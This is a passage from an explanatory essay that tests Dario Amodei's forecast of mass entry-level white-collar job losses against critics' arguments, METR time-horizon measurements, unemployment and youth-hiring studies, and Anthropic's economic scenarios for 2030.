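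America would need 20 million entry-level office jobs for the loss of half of them to produce the lower of those numbers, and 54 million to produce the higher one. The monthly jobs report doesn't count such jobs, so any estimate rests on assumptions. A generous assumption is that half of all employed people, or 82 million, do office or professional work. The result then depends on how many of their jobs are entry-level.

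| Share of office jobs that are entry-level | Entry-level office jobs | Jobs lost if half disappear | Unemployment rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in ten | 8 million | 4 million | 6.5% |
| One in five | 16 million | 8 million | 8.9% |
| One in four | 20 million | 10 million | 10.1% |
| Two in three | 55 million | 27 million | 20.1% |

These rates assume that nobody who loses a job finds another or gives up looking, and that no other jobs appear or disappear. The bottom of Amodei's range is just about reachable if a quarter of office workers count as entry-level. The top would require two-thirds of office jobs to be entry-level, which no ordinary meaning of the term allows. If unemployment did reach 20%, the losses would extend beyond entry-level jobs.

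### Tasks, jobs and slow firms

Another group of critics accepts that AI is very capable but doubts that employers will reorganise around it within five years. The best known are the researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Tawil classes them as "the patient", who expect AI to displace and assist workers gradually over several decades or more. On this view, a firm that buys an AI system still has to find out where it makes mistakes, decide who checks its work and persuade staff to change their habits.

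In November 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan restated the position with Rishi Bommasani in "The missing quadrant in responses to AI". They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. This matters for Amodei's argument because he relies heavily on coding, where programs can be tested in a way that a memo to a client cannot.

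Early experience gives the critics some support. In 2023 IBM predicted that AI would soon be able to replace around 8,000 jobs. Axios' *Ready or not, AI is starting to replace people* reported that two years later the company had replaced a couple of hundred people in human resources and hired more programmers and salespeople. Klarna, a payments company that had set out to test how far AI could replace staff, hired more support workers because customers wanted the option of talking to a person.

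But employers can cut jobs without fully automating any of them. If AI takes over 30% of the tasks of ten junior analysts and the amount of work stays the same, seven analysts can do the rest. The firm doesn't need to dismiss anyone, because it can hire fewer graduates next year. Competition could also push slow firms to adopt AI sooner. Tawil notes that top lawyers often bill more than $1,000 an hour, which gives their clients and rivals a strong incentive to use AI wherever they can.

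In May 2025, Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, went further than Amodei. According to *Anthropic researchers predict a 'pretty terrible decade' for humans* (Nolan, 2025), he expected the number of white-collar workers to fall within five years even if AI progress stalled, and thought a fall "very likely in two", or by May 2027. He said existing methods were good enough, given enough of the right kinds of data. That is a large condition, since much of what an office worker knows isn't written down.

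The labour economist Kathryn Anne Edwards agrees that some firms will manage with 20 people where they once needed 200. But in Platformer's *An economist's case against the AI jobs-pocalypse*, she rejects the claim that the other 180 will never work again. She says most of them will find jobs, because the average spell of unemployment lasts less than three months. She considers a new class of permanently idle Americans "borderline absurd", and says too few people work in jobs exposed to AI to create one.

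Her reminder that most Americans don't work "in AI and tech" is a little unfair to Amodei, who was also talking about finance, law and consulting. She is also reassured by the recovery after the pandemic, but restaurants rehired waiters when customers came back, and a firm whose software reviews contracts won't need its paralegals back. Her point about short spells of unemployment is stronger. A junior employee who loses a job and finds another in three months adds much less to the unemployment rate than one who never does, so unemployment would reach Amodei's range only if people lost their jobs and stayed out of work for a long time.

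Edwards nevertheless agrees with Amodei that the country is unprepared for mass unemployment. She would replace the current benefit with three stages: a short, generous payment that almost anyone out of work could claim, then a medium-term one with counselling, then long-term help with retraining or moving to where the jobs are. She thinks people argue too much about exactly how many jobs AI will destroy. A better system would be worth having whether the figure was 7 million or 7.5 million, and it would also help people who are already out of work for other reasons.

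### The rival executives

Huang was the first prominent industry figure to attack Amodei directly. At a press briefing in Paris on 11 June 2025, he said that he disagreed with "almost everything" Amodei says (Nolan, 2025, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says he disagrees with almost everything*). He argued that everybody's job would change, some jobs would become obsolete and many new ones would appear, because "whenever companies are more productive, they hire more people". In July he added that AI would not cause mass job losses unless "the world runs out of ideas" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Jensen Huang says AI isn't likely to cause mass layoffs*).

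The claim about productive companies is too strong, as the example of the shop with the kiosks shows. A firm that becomes more productive than its rivals often hires more people, but partly because it has taken customers from those rivals, which then need fewer staff. When every firm gets the same tool at once, hiring depends on whether customers want more of what the industry sells.

Huang also accused Amodei of believing that AI was so scary that only Anthropic should build it. An Anthropic spokesperson denied that Amodei had ever said this and said that Amodei stood by his concerns about entry-level jobs. Lichtenberg (2025) reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang* that Amodei himself called the accusation an "outrageous lie" at the end of July. The quarrel about who should build AI is not evidence about jobs, but it helps explain Huang's position,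 since Nvidia sells chips to AI developers and does better when there are more of them. On the day he criticised Amodei, Huang was promoting more than 20 "AI factories" across Europe and a partnership with Mistral, a French competitor of Anthropic.

Two weeks later, the hosts of *Hard Fork* asked OpenAI's leaders on stage about Amodei's 50% figure. Chief operating officer Brad Lightcap replied that "we have no evidence of this" and that he hoped Amodei, as a scientist, would go by the evidence. He said OpenAI worked with businesses of every kind and had yet to see them replacing entry-level workers wholesale. He thought companies worried more about people who had spent 30 years in a routine role and didn't want to use the new tools, while employees in their twenties had already mastered them.

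Lightcap's evidence concerned June 2025, before the period covered by Amodei's forecast had begun. A company that sells AI to employers is well placed to notice mass replacement once it starts, but the lack of mass replacement so far is little evidence about 2028. The point about young workers is more interesting because it reverses Amodei's forecast. Beginners should gain at the expense of older colleagues if employers mainly want people who are good with AI, but they should lose if employers mainly want people with enough experience to catch the AI's mistakes.

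Altman sided with Lightcap, but he expected "real pain", thought whole categories of jobs might disappear and said the change would probably be faster than earlier ones. He disagreed with Amodei that half the jobs could go within a few years, which he said is not how society works. He said people and institutions have a lot of inertia even when the technology is ready, and he thought the inertia would help in this case. Platformer's *Sam Altman upstages the critics*, by one of the podcast's hosts, also presents the disagreement as one about how quickly technology spreads.

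The two companies clashed again in May 2026. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, told a conference on AI ethics at the Vatican that there was "a real possibility" of AI displacing human labour on a very large scale. That same week Altman said he had expected AI to have eliminated more entry-level white-collar jobs by then and was "delighted to be wrong", according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse*. This doesn't contradict what he said in 2025, since one can reject Amodei's 50% and still expect serious losses, but it does mean he had been more worried than he seemed on stage. OpenAI competes with Anthropic for the same customers and was also getting ready to sell shares, so its reassurance deserves as much scepticism as Amodei's alarm.

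## What the evidence since May 2025 shows

In the eighteen months of data since Amodei's warning, AI's capabilities have changed far more than employment has.

### Progress in AI

The seven hours that Anthropic advertised for Claude 4 measure how long the model ran, not how hard the work was or how long a person would have needed to do it. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures difficulty by paying skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and timing them. It then gives an AI model the same tasks and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the time people needed. The model's "time horizon" is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success.

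Models are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for two hours. The chance of success also varies among tasks of the same length, so it isn't 50% on every two-hour task. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of about that length it always succeeded at a third, always failed at a third and had mixed results on the rest.

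Claude 4 looks less impressive on this measure. Its larger version, Opus 4, had a horizon of about 20 minutes at an 80% success rate, according to a forum post by tdo (2025), *tdko's Shortform*. The two figures are compatible, because a model can run for hours on a job it is unlikely to get right.

Progress since then has been very fast. In March 2025, the best models had a 50% horizon of about an hour. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put Anthropic's Opus 4.5 at about five hours and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, at about twelve. Cotra, who works at METR, had guessed in January that the leading model would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, but by March thought this much too conservative. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set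 of tasks, so Cotra's January guess was about right. The paper estimated that horizons were doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

If that pace lasted until May 2030, the horizon would be around 90,000 hours, or 45 years of full-time work. That figure is mostly useful as an example of how risky it is to extend an exponential curve. But even if each doubling took a year from now on, the horizon would pass 300 hours, nearly eight working weeks, before Amodei's deadline.

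The estimated doubling time of AI time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, whereas a plausible systematic error in the human times would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The horizons therefore overstate progress in earlier years more than the rise since March 2025, which began at about an hour.

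A junior analyst's job differs from METR's tasks in more important ways. The tasks are self-contained and most have answers that a computer can check, while office work depends on colleagues, background knowledge and other people's opinions of the result. METR's November update included some tasks that call for judgment, and the models did badly on them. The models designed new tests of AI, but METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

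In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared time horizons estimated from METR's trend with data from OpenAI and Google on their internal use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Amodei was right that AI would keep improving quickly, but a 27-hour horizon on METR's tasks may correspond to a much shorter one in an ordinary office.

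### Unemployment

The official US unemployment rate was 4.2% in May 2025, as first published. It reached 4.4% in February 2026, when employers shed 92,000 jobs (Angelo, 2026, *Anthropic just mapped out which jobs AI could potentially replace*). By June it was back at 4.2%, and the October count of 7.1 million unemployed people also works out to 4.2%. All of these rates are well below 10%, the low end of Amodei's range.

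The national rate could still hide serious trouble among office workers. In *Labor market impacts of AI*, an Anthropic study, Massenkoff and McCrory (2026) looked for it in the occupations where people already use AI most. Their measure, observed exposure, starts from a Labor Department database of the tasks in about 800 occupations. A task counts if a language model could in theory make it at least twice as fast and if people use Claude for it at work often enough to appear in Anthropic's data. Uses that automate the task count in full, and uses that help a worker do it count half. An occupation's score is the average of its tasks' scores, weighted by the time workers spend on each.

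Computer programmers have the highest observed exposure, at 75%. Around 30% of workers, including cooks, lifeguards and motorcycle mechanics, score zero. The scores are well below what AI could do in principle. Language models could speed up 94% of tasks across computer and mathematical occupations, but observed exposure there is only 33%.

Massenkoff and McCrory then used the Current Population Survey, the monthly government survey behind the unemployment rate, to compare the most exposed quarter of workers with the 30% who had zero exposure. They looked at unemployment in both groups before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. If AI were putting people out of work, unemployment should have risen in the exposed group relative to the other. It did so very slightly, by an amount they couldn't distinguish from zero.

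The null result is informative only for effects large enough to detect, and the researchers estimate that they would notice a relative rise of about one percentage point in unemployment among the most exposed workers. They describe a "Great Recession for white-collar workers", in which that group's unemployment doubles from 3% to 6%, as the national rate doubled from 5% to 10% in 2007–09. That rise would be three times the smallest they could detect. But the group makes up only a quarter of workers, so the national rate would rise by about 0.75 points, which might look like a mild slowdown. They calculate that employers would have to lay off everyone in the most exposed tenth of the workforce to bring national unemployment to 13%.

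The comparison has weaknesses. Exposed workers earn 47% more than unexposed workers and are far more likely to have a graduate degree, so a shock that hurt restaurants more than offices could mask an effect of AI. If AI raised unemployment equally in both groups, the comparison would not show it. The exposure measure also relies on one company's product, Claude, though its users probably resemble other AI users well enough for the measure to identify the most exposed occupations.

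Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath* that McCrory repeated the comparison with newer data in July 2026 and got the same result. McCrory concluded that AI had caused no material rise in US unemployment. There were roughly as many job openings as unemployed people. McCrory's explanation was that AI's abilities are "stubbornly jagged". Claude does not handle all the tasks of even one occupation in the Labor Department's database, and complex work still needs someone to direct the AI and catch its mistakes.

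McCrory deserves some credit for independence because he contradicted his chief executive's best-known warning, although their company was preparing to sell shares and so had reasons to sound reassuring. He also said he did not expect unemployment to be noticeably higher a year later, "at least not because of AI".

### Young people's jobs

Figures on hiring give Amodei's forecast more support. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford published the best-known study, "Canaries in the Coal Mine?", in August 2025. They tracked employment by age and occupation using records from ADP, which runs payrolls for millions of American workers. Employment fell by 6–16% among people aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, but held steady or grew among older workers in the same occupations. The losses came mainly from slower hiring and were concentrated in occupations where AI tends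 to automate tasks.

Comparing young workers with older colleagues helps because a slump in an industry should hurt both groups. But it may hurt the young more, because a hiring freeze falls mostly on them. Interest rates rose steeply in 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and many technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic. The Stanford team allowed for shocks to individual firms and got similar results when they left out technology companies, so a simple technology slump is an unlikely explanation. A firm could still freeze junior programming posts and keep hiring receptionists for reasons unrelated to AI, such as the higher cost of programmers.

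Massenkoff and McCrory found something similar in the government survey. Each month, about 2% of people aged 22 to 25 started a new job in an unexposed occupation, and that share was stable. The share starting one in a highly exposed occupation fell by about half a percentage point, and the two shares diverged in 2024. On average since ChatGPT's release, hiring into exposed occupations was 14% lower than in 2022. Workers over 25 saw no such fall. The 14% estimate is only just statistically significant, and surveys often record job changes wrongly.

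Other evidence is less favourable to Amodei. Researchers at Yale's Budget Lab tracked the mix of occupations across the whole workforce and found nothing remarkable by October 2025, although this measure would hardly show a problem confined to people in their early twenties. According to Angelo, the trading firm Citadel Securities pointed out in early 2026 that hiring of software engineers had recently increased. That counts against the view that programmers are the first to lose work, but total hiring could rise without including beginners.

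Unemployment among young workers in exposed occupations has stayed flat. But the survey classifies unemployed people by their last job, so this figure misses the many graduates who haven't had one. Others aren't counted as unemployed because they stay in a job they meant to leave, take a different kind of work or go back to university. Junior hiring could therefore collapse without much effect on the unemployment rate, and Amodei's forecast for entry-level jobs could come true without his forecast for unemployment. Neither is close to coming true yet. Even a 16% fall is only about a third of the 50% he predicted, and it applies to one age group in the most exposed occupations.

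### What 10–20% unemployment would require

Anthropic's economists have worked out what it would take for AI to push unemployment that high. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) treat the economy as a collection of tasks. They multiply the share of work that AI can do by the share of that work for which people use it. In mid-2026 they put the first share at 14% and the second at 10%, so AI had a part in about 1.4% of all work. In their extreme scenario, the shares reach 50% and 60% by the start of 2030, so AI has a part in 30% of all work.

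The part of this work that is automation reduces demand for knowledge workers, who include managers, professionals, sales staff and office staff and make up 62% of employed people. Some displaced workers find jobs elsewhere, but a software engineer needs time to become an electrician, and unemployment rises while they search. The scenarios also differ in how disruptive AI is. In the modest scenario, half of AI's work is automation, and one new human task appears for every two that AI takes over. In the extreme scenario, 90% is automation and no new human tasks appear.

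| Scenario for the start of 2030 | Share of tasks done with AI | GDP compared with no AI | Unemployment | Knowledge-work employment since mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 4% | +1.6% | 3.9% | −0.5% |
| Substantial | 12% | +8.3% | 4.6% | −3.9% |
| Extreme | 30% | +32.4% | 11.9% | −21.5% |

Only the extreme scenario reaches Amodei's range, near its low end. That scenario would mean about 22 million fewer knowledge jobs at today's employment levels. Ten million lost jobs would be enough for 10% unemployment if nobody found other work, but in the model many people do, so reaching 10% takes far more displacement. AI's share of all tasks would also have to grow about twentyfold in three and a half years.

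The unemployment figure depends heavily on how quickly knowledge workers' pay falls when demand for them drops, an assumption that has little to do with AI. The authors assume that half of the adjustment happens within a year. If pay adjusted at once, unemployment in the extreme scenario would be only 3.1%, but knowledge workers would earn 42% less than they would have without AI. If pay adjusted very slowly, unemployment would reach 15.2%. So Amodei's unemployment forecast could turn out wrong because people kept their jobs by accepting large pay cuts.

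The authors attach no probabilities to the three scenarios and say that none can yet be ruled out. The model can't test Amodei's claim about entry-level jobs because it doesn't distinguish junior workers from senior ones. It also leaves out government help, the drop in spending when people lose their wages, which would probably push unemployment higher, and advances in robotics, which could close off the manual jobs that displaced office workers move into.

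According to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, economists who read a draft disagreed about its other flaws. Some questioned whether exposed occupations would shrink at all. Some saw the extreme scenario as a thought experiment, while others felt the modest one understated what the data already show. More than one thought the model might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress.

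In the extreme scenario, the economy is growing by 15% a year by 2030. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy*, reported that Alex Imas and Ben Moll, one of those readers, dismissed forecasts of double-digit growth within a decade. Moll thinks AI insiders extrapolate from their own industry to the whole economy. He says such growth would require, among other things, automation to spread faster than it ever has. Recent adoption figures support his view. The payments company Ramp found that 56.1% of businesses in its data paid for AI in August 2026, up only 0.4 percentage points from the month before. Whether a business pays for AI is also weak evidence of how much work the AI does there.

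In the model, almost all of the difference between the scenarios appears after 2027. An economy on its way to 12% unemployment would look much the same in late 2026 as one where AI hardly matters, so today's low rate is weak evidence against Amodei's prediction. Anton Korinek expects the next year or two to show how fast AI's capabilities and use are growing, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*, though other economic shocks could obscure the early signs.

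### What to watch before May 2030

| Observation | Would support the forecast | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment among the most exposed workers | Rises by several points relative to the unexposed | Stays level with theirs as AI use spreads |
| Hiring at ages 22–25 in exposed occupations | Keeps falling, and slows for older workers too | Recovers while AI use grows |
| Share of tasks done with AI at the start of 2028 | About 7%, as the extreme scenario's growth curves imply | About 2%, as in the modest scenario |
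| AI's performance on open-ended work | Approaches that of skilled professionals | Stays far behind its performance on checkable tasks |

McCrory's prediction offers an earlier test. If unemployment has clearly risen more among exposed workers than among everyone else by July 2027, he will have been wrong and Amodei's timetable will look much more plausible.

A national unemployment rate of 10% would not be enough to prove Amodei right, because an ordinary recession could produce it. In 2020, workers whose jobs were not exposed to AI suffered much more than those whose jobs were, since their work was more likely to have to be done in person. Unemployment caused by AI should affect the exposed workers more, at least at first, and should persist among office workers after output recovers.

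The claim about half of entry-level jobs is harder to check because there is no official count of them. Payroll records like ADP's are the closest substitute. If employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations were down by about half in May 2030, with no matching rise in junior jobs in other office occupations, Amodei would have been right about entry-level jobs, regardless of the unemployment rate.
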